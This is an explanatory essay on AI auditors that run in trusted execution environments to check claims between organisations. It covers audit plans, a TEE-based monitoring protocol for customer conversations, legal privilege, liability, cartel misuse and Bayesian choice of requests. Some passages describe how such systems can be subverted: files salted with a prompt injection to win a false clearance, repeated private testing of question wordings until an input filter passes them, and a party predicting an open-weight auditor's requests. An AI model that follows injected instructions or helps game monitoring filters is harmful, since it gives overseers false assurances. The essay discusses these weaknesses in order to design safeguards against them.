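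A and B then list the systems the auditor may access. In the hospital case these would include the computers used for training, the storage that holds the datasets, any cloud accounts A rents, and probably the backups, since a dataset A deleted in March may survive in a copy from February. B should also ask about subsidiaries and contractors, because otherwise A could truthfully say it hadn't trained on the notes even if a sister company had.

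The plan also identifies the model, its tools and its instructions. With an open-weight model, the parties can record a digital fingerprint of the parameters, so that nobody can substitute another version unnoticed. A model that its developer runs as an online service may be more capable, but the developer can change or withdraw it and receives whatever the auditor reads. Rowstron accepted this compromise and tested the prototype with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In that design A, the disclosing organisation, supplies the account, so that its existing confidentiality terms with the developer apply. B might prefer an account in the operator's name, because A could end the audit by closing its own account.

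Finding an operator may be difficult. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else* gives the example of an intermediary that looks after data from a hospital and a bank. An organisation that understands healthcare and banking well enough to do this usually works in those industries, so it may have a conflict of interest.

The parties agree which answers the auditor may give to each question, such as yes, no or cannot tell. They also need a deletion date and a list of exceptions, so that some evidence survives for a later dispute. In Rowstron's design, both sides receive a detailed log of the audit, encrypted so that only A, the disclosing organisation, can open it. A can then use the log to defend itself in court without exposing its secrets to B. The log helps B only if the contract requires A to unlock it for a judge or an arbitrator.

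The Gujarat experiment is a good reason to fix the operator's fee in advance. A separate budget should cover follow-up requests, since an operator that pays for them out of its fee has a reason to make few.

The most important term may be what happens if A refuses an auditor's request. If refusing has no consequence, a disclosing organisation with something to hide will refuse the request that would expose it. A and B could agree that the auditor may not clear A on a question while a relevant request remains open, and that B may treat the claim as unproven after, say, fourteen days. But A can have innocent reasons to refuse. The file might contain legal advice, or data that A has promised another customer to keep secret. The parties should agree beforehand which grounds for refusal are acceptable, what A must offer in place of the file, such as a redacted copy, and who can settle disagreements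 quickly.

### A plan that a computer can run

In the auditor-in-a-box prototype, the plan is also the program. It is a graph of linked steps, each of which is an input, a computation or an output. Some computations are ordinary Python code, which both parties sign word for word. Others are calls to a model, for which the parties specify a particular open-weight model and a "constitution", a written set of rules that the step must satisfy. Both parties sign the links between steps as well as the steps themselves.

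The main example in *Auditor in a box* is monitoring customers' conversations with an AI model. AI companies want to check these conversations for misuse, but some customers insist on zero data retention. The company can then check each message as it arrives, but cannot look back over a series of messages that are harmless individually and dangerous together. These customers have a reason to insist, because someone could make a bioweapons classifier look for political opinions instead by changing its description, which customers never see.

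As a compromise, the AI company keeps the conversations but encrypts them so that only the program inside the TEE can read them. In the demonstration, Alice, a customer, discloses her messages, and OpenBrain, an invented AI company, relies on the result. The plan has three stages:

- Input filter: a model compares OpenBrain's question with the published monitoring policy and marks it valid or invalid. An invalid question never runs.
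- Query stage: the model applies the approved question to Alice's messages.
- Output filter: ordinary code searches the result for personal details and withholds any count that covers fewer than three items. A further step checks the result against the policy, and OpenBrain sees it only if it passes.

OpenBrain may ask only what percentage of the conversations are about work and what percentage are personal. It receives the totals but none of the text.

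Some of these stages are more reliable than others. Ordinary code can guarantee that only totals leave the TEE, whatever happens inside. The input filter depends on a model's judgement of a question that OpenBrain wrote. Because the model is open-weight, OpenBrain can privately test different wordings until one passes. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, which appears to describe the same protocol, states that out-of-scope questions are never evaluated, but this is true only of questions the model classifies as out of scope.

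The developers acknowledge that the demonstration is unfinished. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see both sets of data. The TEE may lose plans and data when it restarts, and two ordinary users would find the interface hard to use. No real counterparty has yet tried to break the system's guarantees. The developers also consider plan-writing only partly solved. They compare it to drafting a contract, with one side proposing and the other editing, and want tools that show both sides how a prompt would behave on data they have not seen. So far they have built a simple plan editor and a chart of the tradeoff between false alarms and misses for different prompts.

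### Fixed plan or free investigation?

A plan of this kind is predictable, since both sides can read every step before they sign. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a design for testing AI models, is similarly strict. The auditor's code, the model and the test data all go into TEEs before the test runs, and the results go to a public registry. This approach suits a benchmark because the auditor knows all the questions at the start.

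Many useful questions arise during an investigation. If the auditor learns from a log that an unlisted dataset exists, for example, nobody could have put a request for it in the original plan. A can also see from a fixed plan where the auditor will not look. If both sides must sign every change of scope, as in the monitoring protocol, A can stop an awkward line of inquiry by declining to sign.

An open-ended investigation is harder for A to accept, because A cannot tell which files the auditor will open and may suspect B of steering it towards trade secrets. But A usually cares most about what B learns. If ordinary code limits the report to a few agreed answers, A can give the auditor considerable freedom in what it reads.

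Rowstron's prototype comes close to this. The auditor can only list the files, search them or read one. It chooses its own requests, up to a budget of, for example, 50 per question and 40 questions per session. The resulting 2,000 requests are ample for a software project. In the hospital case, at one record per request, they would cover a twentieth of the training runs, so A and B would have to scale the budget to the data. They should also set it together, because Rowstron's design lets the disclosing organisation set both limits. That organisation must also countersign each verdict before the auditor can issue a certificate, so A could block a verdict it dislikes. B could address this by having the contract treat a missing signature as a refusal.

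A list of permitted request types can be more specific than Rowstron's. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that would give outside evaluators certain signals about a model's internal computations but never its raw parameters. A's lawyers could save time by approving each type of request once. But nobody might think to list the decisive evidence, such as a chat between two engineers about where the notes came from.

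Another option is for A to approve each question individually. In OpenMined's PySyft system, the auditor downloads mock data with the same structure as the real data, writes code against it and sends the code to the owner. If the owner agrees, the code runs on the real data and the auditor receives the answer. The auditor can propose almost anything, which a fixed interface would not allow. *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website, describes a trial that ended in November 2023. Four outside researchers sent questions about recommendation systems to LinkedIn and the video site DailyMotion, without direct access to the underlying logs. The case study concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight, but a trial with four researchers and two willing companies is limited evidence for such a broad claim. An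 unwilling company could reject any question it feared, and even if A approved every question, it would learn in advance what B suspected.

Random challenges avoid giving that notice. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes an arrangement in which the discloser gives the verifier a commitment to each record as the record is created. The verifier later picks some records at random, and the discloser must enter the originals into a secure environment that produces an answer in an agreed format. The discloser knows the form of the question in advance but not which records it will concern. This works well for sampling a large archive, but random selection doesn't let the verifier follow up a suspicious log.

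*Auditor in a box* proposes leaving the discretion to a human evaluator with access to an AI developer's data and part of its code. The evaluator would decide which questions are worth asking and turn each into a fixed, automated check that might release one bit a week. They would return from time to time to confirm that the checks were still connected to the real systems and to look for new questions. This seems practical and resembles existing work, since METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already placed a tester inside Anthropic. But it brings back the problem of a human who sees and remembers A's secrets.

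For the hospital audit, the best combination is probably to fix the questions and permitted answers, let the auditor choose what to read within the listed systems, and allow it a small number of requests for material outside them. A could contest these requests before the arbitrator but not veto them.

### Does A lose legal privilege by opening its files?

A may have innocent reasons for refusing a request, and the hardest to deal with is the need to protect legal advice. A's files might include an email in which its lawyer considers whether the contract with B permits fine-tuning on clinical notes. That email would certainly be relevant to the audit. In the United States, attorney-client privilege normally lets A keep such an email out of court, but A usually loses the privilege if it voluntarily shows the email to an outsider. Patients who later sued A could then demand a copy.

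The closest ruling on AI tools is *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), from a federal court in New York. Bradley Heppner, an executive who knew that prosecutors were investigating him for fraud, had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write reports on his possible defence. The FBI found about 31 documents of these exchanges when it searched his home. Judge Rakoff ruled that the prosecutors could read them because Claude is not a lawyer, Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on what users typed and to pass it to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff added that even if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had given up the privilege, "just as if he had shared it with any other third party".

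The ruling does not mean that every use of AI destroys privilege. The National Law Review attributes the result to two facts, the consumer privacy terms and the absence of a lawyer's direction, and treats the use of a business AI service by someone with a lawyer as an open question. A joint audit would have better privacy terms, because the operator would promise not to keep the data or train on it. It would be weaker on the lawyer's direction. Rakoff suggested that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent. A's lawyers could rely on that suggestion when they use an AI model to search A's own files. They would find it much harder to describe a joint auditor as their agent, because B has also hired it and will receive its report.

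Other courts may disagree with Rakoff. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided the same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a plaintiff without a lawyer hand over material about her use of ChatGPT, according to Proskauer's *Michigan federal court protects AI assisted litigation work product*. That decision concerned work product, the separate protection for material that someone prepares for a lawsuit, so it would not cover most of A's ordinary business records. Legal writers are also divided. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI functions as an interlocutor* defends the Heppner ruling against two critics who say Rakoff was wrong to treat the machine as a party to a conversation. None of these rulings involved an auditor working for two sides.

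A confidentiality clause between A and B would only partly solve the problem. The Evidence Rules Committee, which drafted Rule 502 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, accepted that parties can agree to avoid the usual loss of privilege, but noted that their agreement cannot bind anyone else without a court order. A court can enforce such an agreement between the parties. National Law Review's *Company wins Rule 502 privilege battle* reports a case in which a court held the government to one it had made with a company. So B could promise not to argue that A had waived its privilege, but that promise would not stop B's patients from arguing it.

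Rule 502(d) offers stronger protection. A federal court can order that a disclosure connected with a lawsuit before it does not waive privilege, and the order also binds outsiders in other federal and state cases. This would suit Forethought's example of a lawsuit, where the auditor would have to read the documents that the privilege protects and a judge would be available to make the order. The hospital audit has no judge, and Rule 502 does not cover a private audit because it applies to disclosures in federal proceedings or to federal agencies. Congress also did not intend the rule to let companies show a document to one outsider and withhold it from the rest. The law firm McGuireWoods quotes the rule's sponsor as saying that it gives courts no basis to let parties agree to such a "selective waiver".

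Even where Rule 502 applies, A should not show the auditor only the legal advice that helps its case. According to a report to the U.S. Congress on the bill, a waiver normally covers only the information disclosed, but it can extend to the wider subject if the holder intentionally used privileged material in a misleading way.

Outside a lawsuit, A's safest course is to withhold privileged files from the auditor and give it a list of them, with dates, authors and commitments. The access statement can then report how many files A withheld as privileged. To stop A from labelling embarrassing files as legal advice, the parties could have an independent lawyer inspect a sample, although A would want to check first that showing the lawyer the files would not waive the privilege.

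### Other people's data

A's training records probably also contain data from its other customers, who have not agreed to an audit for B's benefit. If A's contracts with them forbid disclosure, A needs their consent before it opens those files. OpenMined suggests building consent into the software when several organisations put data into one TEE, by giving each a veto over any use of its own data. But if a customer used its veto, the auditor could not check that customer's data, where B's notes might have ended up. B should find out before it signs whether any data will be excluded from the audit.

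If B, the hospital group, is in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies. It treats B as the controller of its patients' data and A, which handles the data on B's behalf, as a processor. Article 28 requires a contract under which A follows B's documented instructions, and A cannot bring in another processor, such as the operator of an AI auditor, without B's authorisation. The same article obliges A to give B the information it needs to check compliance and to allow audits, including by an auditor that B appoints. B may therefore already have a legal right to much of what the joint contract offers.

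The regulation also requires organisations to process only the personal data they need for their purpose, which conflicts with Forethought's idea that the auditor should review all of A's data. This limit applies even when the auditor runs inside a TEE, because the regulation covers automated processing whether or not a person sees the data. A and B could have the auditor work in stages, starting with the run records and the lists of datasets, and opening files about individual people only if those records or lists pointed to a possible breach.

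De-identification also affects whether privacy law covers the data. Under the GDPR, notes without names generally remain personal data for anyone who could reasonably link them back to patients, while American health privacy rules exempt data that meets their own de-identification standard. Something that counts as a breach under the contract's wide definition might therefore be lawful in one country and unlawful in another. The auditor should answer the factual questions and leave the legal conclusion to lawyers.

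### Who is liable for a wrong report?

Suppose the auditor clears A, B renews its contract with A, and a journalist then finds B's patients' records in A's training data. Joint hiring puts B in a better position than many people who rely on audits. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that accountants who had carelessly certified a company's balance sheet were not liable in negligence to a lender who had relied on it. The House of Lords was similarly restrictive about investors' claims in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990). Those claimants had not hired the accountants, whereas B has a contract with the auditor's operator and can sue on it. The patients usually cannot, unless A and B give them rights under that contract.

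Winning would still be difficult. Courts have often decided what a competent accountant would have noticed, but they have no settled standard for an AI auditor. The operator will probably cap its liability, perhaps at the size of its fee, and open-weight model licences typically disclaim the developer's responsibility for errors. B can protect itself better by having A promise directly that the claim is true and that A has not withheld or altered relevant records, and agree to compensate B if either promise proves false. A knows the facts and would profit from any deception, so it makes sense for A to bear the loss.

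The technical designs depend on these contract terms. Rowstron concedes that a disclosing organisation could plant a prompt injection in its files and obtain a false clearance. The system keeps a signed record of everything the auditor read, so that the victim can prove the attack later. *Auditor in a box* likewise relies on the threat of a lawsuit to deal with confirmed attacks. Neither defence deters A unless the contract sets a penalty. In Rowstron's design, A also holds the detailed record, so B would need the right to have a third party open it, and some reason to suspect an attack.

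### Rivals, cartels and surveillance

Competition law matters when A and B are rivals. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act both prohibit agreements that restrict competition, and rivals who exchange confidential plans can break these laws, even through an intermediary. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, a software company, alleging that it recommended rents using confidential data that landlords had given it. An output limit reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because even a yes or no can reveal a confidential plan, such as whether A will raise its prices in March.

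The agreement that the audit enforces may be a greater problem than the audit itself. For example, two AI developers might promise each other to delay releasing a powerful model until it passes certain safety tests, and hire an auditor to check that both comply. Even if the auditor leaks nothing, a promise between competitors to hold back a product can restrict competition, whatever the motive. The developers would need legal advice before signing, and perhaps approval from a regulator.

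The same auditor would be useful to people whose agreements are harmful by design, such as price-fixing cartels. Suppose a cartel member gains an extra *g* each month by secretly undercutting the agreed price, and the others have a probability *q* of noticing in any given month. On average the cheat collects *g*/*q* before they catch it. If *q* is 5 per cent, that is twenty months of extra profit, which may well be worth the punishment. If an auditor raises *q* to 50 per cent, it is only two months, and a cartel that would have collapsed might survive.

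Forethought, which raises this worry, gives three replies. First, better coordination has very large benefits, including helping the rest of society organise against cartels and plotters. Second, somebody will probably build these tools anyway, so it is better for people who care about the risks to start early and influence the design. Third, some applications have little potential for misuse. This last reply does not help much here, because Forethought's examples are transparent ways of running group discussions and widely available tools for analysing an organisation's rules, not confidential monitoring. The second reply is a reason to build joint auditors carefully, but it does little to show that they will do more good than harm. Forethought considers it an open question whether the benefits outweigh the risks overall.

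An operator could refuse plans in which rivals check each other's prices or output. That would stop careless cartels, but a determined one could avoid the operator by running open-source software on a TEE it rented itself. It would still have to write its agreement down as a precise plan and sign it, creating the kind of evidence cartels usually try to avoid.

Governments could misuse the technology too. In a discussion of *On TEEs for privacy preserving monitoring in AI governance*, one commenter objects that monitoring that protects privacy is a short step from monitoring that does not, and that someone will take it. Another replies that users of ordinary AI services already confide in companies that can read everything they type, so a service that can prove it keeps their messages confidential would protect them better. The reply is convincing for people whose conversations are already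 exposed, but weaker for a customer with zero data retention, whose messages the company would otherwise have deleted. The monitoring protocol requires both parties to sign before anyone can widen the search, but a government with power over both could compel them to sign.

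## How should the auditor choose what to ask for?

The plan fixes the questions and lists the systems the auditor may open, but the auditor still has to decide where to look. In the hospital case, an AI model could probably read all 40,000 of A's run records, but opening the backups, the engineers' messages and the training files behind every run would take far more work and expose much more of A's business. The auditor needs to work out which requests are worth that work and exposure, while allowing for the possibility that A is working out the same thing.

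### Turning suspicions into requests

The auditor can start by listing the ways A's claim could be false. It gives each one a probability and asks which record would look different if it had happened. With invented probabilities, the start of the list might look like this:

| How the claim could be false | Probability before the audit | Record that would probably look different |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers fine-tuned a model on edited notes, then deleted their copy | 10% | Log of data deletions |
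| A bought a broker's dataset that contained the notes | 3% | Purchase records and the dataset's index |
| A model wrote invented notes from the real ones, and A trained on those | 2% | Records of jobs that generated text |
| A used the notes to choose between versions of a model | 1% | Test results stored with each version |

The "Bayesian knowledge graph" that Forethought suggests would be a much larger version of this table, with links between the rows. Even a long table may omit the true explanation, so the auditor should also make some requests that do not depend on any suspicion.

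Suppose, for simplicity, that there is a 10 per cent chance that A fine-tuned on the edited notes, and that otherwise it kept its promise. The fine-tuning would have involved only four of the 40,000 runs. A had to delete B's notes when the service contract ended, and its deletion log would look irregular if, for example, someone had copied the folder the day before. Suppose that the log is irregular in 60 per cent of breaches and, because of ordinary carelessness, in 5 per cent of cases where A kept its promise.

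Out of 1,000 organisations in A's position, 100 would have committed the breach, and 60 of those would have an irregular log. Of the 900 honest ones, 45 would have one too. So an irregular log comes from a breach in 60 cases out of 105, or 57 per cent. This is Bayes' rule:

P(breach | irregular) = P(irregular | breach) × P(breach) / P(irregular) = (0.6 × 0.1) / 0.105 = 0.57

If the log is regular, the same calculation gives 4.5 per cent.

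The probability of a breach after seeing the log depends heavily on the starting probability. If B starts at 30 per cent, an irregular log raises it to 84 per cent, but if A starts at 1 per cent, the same log raises it only to 11 per cent. The two sides are more likely to agree on how strong the evidence is, because an irregular log is twelve times as common among breaches as among clean cases, whatever either side believed at the start.

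To compare requests before seeing the results, the auditor can use expected information gain, a measure that the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956. It relies on entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p*, the entropy is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 bit when the odds are even and zero when the answer is certain. The expected gain from a request is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer. At a probability of 10 per cent, the entropy is 0.47 bits. An irregular log, which has a 10.5 per cent chance of occurring, would raise it to 0.99 bits, and a regular one would lower it to 0.26. The average is 0.34, so the expected gain is about 0.13 bits.

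The auditor could instead open the training files behind 299 runs chosen at random. If a breach affected 1 per cent of the runs, this sample would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. (299 is the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is below 5 per cent.) But if the breach affected only four runs, the chance would be about 3 per cent, and the expected information gain 0.01 bits. One deletion log would therefore be expected to provide about thirteen times as much information as 299 sets of training files. If the breach affected 400 runs, the sample would provide more information than the log, with an expected gain of about 0.4 bits.

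The auditor also has to consider the cost of a request, including what it exposes. Suppose that the engineers' messages mention the notes in 70 per cent of breaches and 1 per cent of clean cases. Reading them has an expected gain of 0.24 bits, almost twice that of the log. But if A and B price the log at 500 dollars and the messages at 5,000, mostly because the messages contain private conversations, the log yields about five times as much information per dollar, so the auditor should ask for the log first. If the two records are independent once we know whether there was a breach, reading the messages would then have an expected gain of 0.44 bits after an irregular log and 0.13 after a regular one.

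Choosing the request that scores best on its own can be short-sighted. A list of A's cloud accounts would give almost no evidence of whether A broke its promise, but without it the auditor might never learn that the decisive account existed. It therefore makes sense to ask for inventories early, despite their low scores.

### When to stop

Bits measure uncertainty without regard to what a mistake would cost. In the example from the previous section, a false clearance cost B 19 million dollars and a false alarm cost A one million, so the auditor reported a breach whenever the probability of one was above 5 per cent. After a regular deletion log, the probability is 4.5 per cent, so the auditor could clear A after a single request. An operator that wanted to please A would want to stop there, which is a good reason to write the stopping rule into the plan.

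Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, base their rule on the expected value of perfect information, which is how much better the decision would turn out, on average, if the decision-maker knew the truth. After the regular log, clearing A carries a 4.5 per cent risk of a 19-million-dollar mistake, so knowing the truth would be worth about 850,000 dollars. After an irregular log, the auditor would report a breach, with a 43 per cent risk of a one-million-dollar mistake, so knowing the truth would be worth about 430,000 dollars. Knowing the truth would therefore be worth about twice as much after the regular log, even though the auditor is much less uncertain then.

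Reading the messages at that point would reduce the expected cost of a mistake by about 585,000 dollars. The auditor should ask for them unless A can show that exposing them would cost more than that. If the messages also show no sign of a breach, the probability of a breach falls to 1.4 per cent, and knowing for certain whether there was one would be worth about 266,000 dollars.

Fletcher and Stevenson's rule is to continue as long as

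ρ × EVPI > *c*

where ρ is the probability that the next document contains relevant evidence, EVPI is the value of perfect information and *c* is the cost of reading the document. For evidence that would settle the question by itself, this seems to stop too early. Suppose that the next step is to open the files behind one run chosen at random. The chance that there was a breach and that this run is one of the four is about 1.4 in a million. Finding it would avoid a loss of 19 million, so the check is worth about 27 dollars. The published rule values it at 37 cents, because EVPI already allows for the small chance that there is a breach to find and ρ allows for it again.

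Fletcher and Stevenson tested the rule on patents, where one earlier document describing the invention is enough to defeat an application. Half of their 1,000 test applications had such a document in the collection. In the most cautious setting, the simplest version of the rule required reading 3.4 documents on average and reached the right decision 89 per cent of the time. A rival method designed to find a set share of the relevant documents required reading 2,148 and was always right. In this setting the rule can go wrong only by missing a document that exists, so it must have let through about 22 per cent of the applications that should have failed, which in an audit would be false clearances.

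The rule still did better overall in the paper because each document was counted as costing a thousandth of the total amount at stake. In the hospital example, that would be 20,000 dollars a document. An AI auditor should be able to read a document for a tiny fraction of that, so it should read far more documents before it stops.

Some questions depend on a pattern across many records, such as whether a company's accounts show that it can pay its debts. In Fletcher and Stevenson's *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026), the reader stops once the margin of error around the current estimate excludes the threshold that matters. The method was tested on 135 questions about the accuracy of medical tests. For false positive rates, it gave the same answer as the full evidence 97 per cent of the time and skipped 85 per cent of the documents. For sensitivity, the figures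 were 92.6 and 74 per cent. The method suits questions about averages, so it would not suit the hospital claim, where four bad runs out of 40,000 hardly change any average.

### What changes when A can hide things

Researchers have tested parts of this method with language models, mainly in guessing games. In Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues' *BED-LLM* (2025), a model plays 20 Questions. At each turn it lists a varied set of possible solutions, rules out any that conflict with earlier answers, drafts several questions and asks the one with the highest expected information gain. This raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with simply telling the model to ask a question.

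The models' probabilities were poor. They put too much weight on a few possibilities, and even GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, often suggested ones that earlier answers had ruled out. This is a serious weakness in an audit. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) notes that the model's probabilities should ideally be close to the true ones for the calculation to work. A and B could reduce the problem by agreeing beforehand on a table of probabilities for common records.

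In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) trained models to ask informative questions without doing BED-LLM's calculation each time. The trained models needed less than a twenty-fifth of the compute BED-LLM uses. Training more than doubled a small model's success rate at 20 Questions and improved its information gathering in a medical diagnosis test it had not trained on. For a model twice the size, the gains at 20 Questions were only 4.2 points for animals and 1.8 for plants.

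In 20 Questions, the other player tells the truth, but A might lie. If the auditor ruled out every possibility that conflicted with A's answers, it would rule out the right one as soon as A lied about it.

A can also say nothing. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why silence often fails to protect a seller. Suppose that sellers know the quality of their goods on a scale from 1 to 10 and can prove it for free. A buyer who sees no proof will assume the average quality of the sellers who stay silent. The sellers of 10s therefore show their proof, which lowers the average for the rest. The sellers of 9s then show theirs, and so on until only the sellers of 1s have nothing to gain by showing proof. Economists call this unravelling. In a lecture, Frechette (2017) contrasts it with cheap talk, where nobody can check the messages and, in theory, they transmit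 no information.

If everyone knows that A has the deletion log and could hand it over without harming itself, the auditor should treat a refusal like an irregular log and raise the probability of a breach to 57 per cent. But this argument fails if the log contains a trade secret or legal advice, because an honest A might also refuse.

It also fails if A may not have the log. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one who has no news. Suppose that only 80 per cent of organisations like A keep deletion logs, that those with a regular log always produce it, and that those with an irregular log say they have none. The auditor would then hear "we have no log" in 68 per cent of breaches and 24 per cent of clean cases, and that answer would raise the probability of a breach to only 24 per cent. If half of organisations kept logs, it would raise it to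 14 per cent. A dishonest A can therefore deny having a log more safely when many organisations keep none, and an honest A that really has none still comes under suspicion.

The plan can mostly remove this excuse by listing the records that A must keep from the day it signs. For older records, A should state which ones exist before it learns what the auditor will request. The auditor needs other evidence, such as gaps in the numbering, to check that statement.

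### Which records to check when A can prepare

An auditor that always makes the request with the highest expected gain is easy to predict. If it is an open-weight model, A can run a copy and see that it asks for the deletion log first. If A is dishonest, it would then tidy the log. Once the log is irregular in only 5 per cent of breaches, the same rate as in clean cases, the auditor's first request no longer helps it detect a breach.

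*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a related problem, in which a listener can check only part of what a speaker says. For example, a worker says he did well in both his previous jobs, and the employer has time to call only one former boss. No rule can prevent every mistake. Suppose one worker did well in both jobs, another only in the first and a third only in the second, and all three claim to have done well in both. The employer will either sometimes reject the one who did well in both or sometimes hire at least one of the others. The probabilities of a mistake for the three workers always add up to at least one.

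It can help to let the speaker choose the evidence. Suppose the worker's performance in each job is scored between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely, and the employer wants the two scores to total at least 1. If he always checks the first job and hires anyone who scored at least a half, he is wrong a quarter of the time. If he lets the worker choose which job to prove and demands a score of at least two thirds, he is wrong a sixth of the time, and no other rule does better. This works because one excellent score is good evidence of a high total. But the hospital claim is false if A broke its promise anywhere, so finding one system clean is little evidence that the others are, and A would always choose a clean one to show.

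In other cases, choosing at random is better. Suppose a suspect's lawyer says that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one of them. If each testimony can take ten values, the best predictable rule gives the wrong result for 9 of the 100 possible pairs. Tossing a coin to choose the witness reduces the expected number of mistakes to 5. When the testimonies agree, the lawyer has to misreport one of them to claim a contradiction, and he can no longer be sure that the judge will investigate the other.

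Glazer and Rubinstein assume that the facts are already settled and that the listener cannot punish a liar. In an audit, A may be able to choose where to break its promise, and the contract can include a penalty, so the audit is an inspection game. Suppose that A could run the forbidden training on its own computers and gain 3 million dollars, or run it in a smaller cloud account and gain 1 million. The auditor can inspect only one of them thoroughly. If the auditor finds the training, A gains nothing and pays 5 million.

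If the auditor always inspects A's own computers, A will use the cloud and make a million. If it always inspects the cloud, A will make three. Now suppose that the auditor inspects A's own computers with probability *q* and the cloud account otherwise. A's average profit, in millions, is then:

- own computers: 3(1 − *q*) − 5*q* = 3 − 8*q*
- cloud account: *q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 6*q* − 5

Both are negative when *q* lies between 3/8 and 5/6, so A does better by keeping its promise. The auditor can send up to five out of six inspections to the more tempting place, as long as A cannot tell which inspections will go elsewhere. If the penalty is below about 1.7 million dollars, no value of *q* deters A from using both places, and the auditor would have to inspect more often.

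A human inspector would find it hard to stick to this policy. If the threat of a check deters A from cheating, the inspector will find nothing and so has little reason to check. Once A realises this, the threat stops working, and the usual prediction is that A will cheat occasionally and the inspector will check occasionally. An AI auditor could avoid this problem if ordinary code made the draw and the plan required the auditor to follow it. A and B could exchange commitments to secret numbers, then contribute those numbers to the draw, so that neither side could control the result.

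Economists who study tax and insurance claims have reached a similar conclusion. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png found in 1989 that when it costs money to verify a claim, the best policy is to audit at random.

### How lawyers search large archives

Random requests also show how much a targeted search has missed. Lawyers have the most experience with this, because a party to a lawsuit may have to find a few thousand relevant documents among a million.

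Many use a method called continuous active learning. A reviewer starts with a keyword search and marks some of the results as relevant or irrelevant. An algorithm learns from these marks, scores the rest of the archive and gives the reviewer the highest-scoring documents. The reviewer marks those too, and the cycle repeats until relevant documents become rare.

Cormack and Grossman, in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014), compared this method, continuous active learning, with training the algorithm on random documents. They ran eight search tasks on archives of roughly 290,000 to 1.1 million documents, using earlier human judgements in place of a live reviewer. With continuous active learning, a reviewer would have had to read between 4,000 and 18,000 documents to find 75 per cent of the relevant ones. With random training,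 the range was 7,000 to 99,000, even though the researchers used hindsight to pick the best amount of training.

Active learning needs relevant examples to learn from. In one of the eight tasks, only one document in 400 was relevant, and a random starting batch of 1,000 contained two. Finding 75 per cent of the relevant documents then meant going through 637,000 documents, compared with 6,000 when the search started from keywords. Four bad runs among 40,000 are 25 times rarer than the relevant documents in that task, and a random batch of 1,000 runs would usually contain none of them.

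In the hospital case, B has the original notes, so the auditor does not have to wait for an example to turn up. B could give the auditor a few of the notes in confidence, together with edited and summarised versions. That may be enough to begin, since *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a version of the method that needs only a short query or a single relevant document. Reviewers have also used active learning in Irish litigation, and *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2024) compares two tools they had used there on the same documents.

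The 2014 study left open when a reviewer should stop. Stopping when the search no longer finds anything is risky, because the algorithm may have failed to recognise a whole class of relevant documents. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that no amount of reading inside the selected set can rule this out. Two archives could have identical selected documents, with everything outside the selection irrelevant in one and relevant in the other. A reviewer who reads only the selected documents cannot tell the archives apart. Likewise, if A chooses which files the auditor may see, the auditor cannot put a limit on what the others contain, even by reading those files perfectly.

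The reviewer can remedy this by taking a random sample from the part the search left out. If *n* random checks find no relevant items, the reviewer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the share of relevant items in that part is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 299 checks, this limit is just under 1 per cent.

That is reassuring only if relevant documents are common. If 1 per cent of an archive is relevant and a sample shows that missed relevant documents make up at most 0.5 per cent of the archive, the search may still have missed half of the relevant documents. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also show that no cleverer sampling scheme can do much better when there is nothing to find. The number of checks needed is roughly proportional to the size of the unread pool divided by the number of missed items the reviewer wants to rule out. To be 95 per cent confident of catching a breach that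 involved four of 40,000 runs, the auditor would have to open the files behind about 21,000 of them.

These guarantees assume that the reviewer recognises every relevant item. If an AI auditor spots only 80 per cent of the bad runs it opens, it needs 373 checks instead of 299 to get the same assurance about a breach affecting 1 per cent of runs. The guarantees also require the parties to settle the search method before anyone looks at the sample. If the sample turns up a file the search missed and the auditor improves the search, it has to draw a new sample to test the improved version.

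### A workable request policy

Suppose that A and B can afford 1,000 detailed requests in the hospital case, each for one record or for the training files behind one run. A reasonable plan would be:

1. Before the auditor names any record, A lists its systems, states which records it keeps and hands over commitments to them.
2. The auditor makes about 500 targeted requests. It ranks the candidates by expected information per dollar, counting exposure as a cost, and draws at random from the best few, so that A cannot be sure which will come next.
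3. It opens the files behind 299 runs drawn at random from those the targeted search did not select.
4. It keeps about 200 requests for following up surprises, such as a dataset that appears in a log but in none of A's inventories. It spends any left over on further random runs, so that A cannot infer from the number of requests whether the auditor is suspicious.
5. It stops early only if it confirms a breach. Otherwise it completes the random sample, and it does not clear A while a request is outstanding or another affordable request would be worth more than it costs.

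How to divide the requests is a judgement. If A and B mainly feared a widespread breach, they should put more into the random sample, and if they feared a small, well-hidden one, they should put more into targeted and follow-up requests. Even all 1,000 requests would give weak protection against a breach touching four runs if the targeted requests failed, because the 500 random checks would have only about a 5 per cent chance of finding any of the four.

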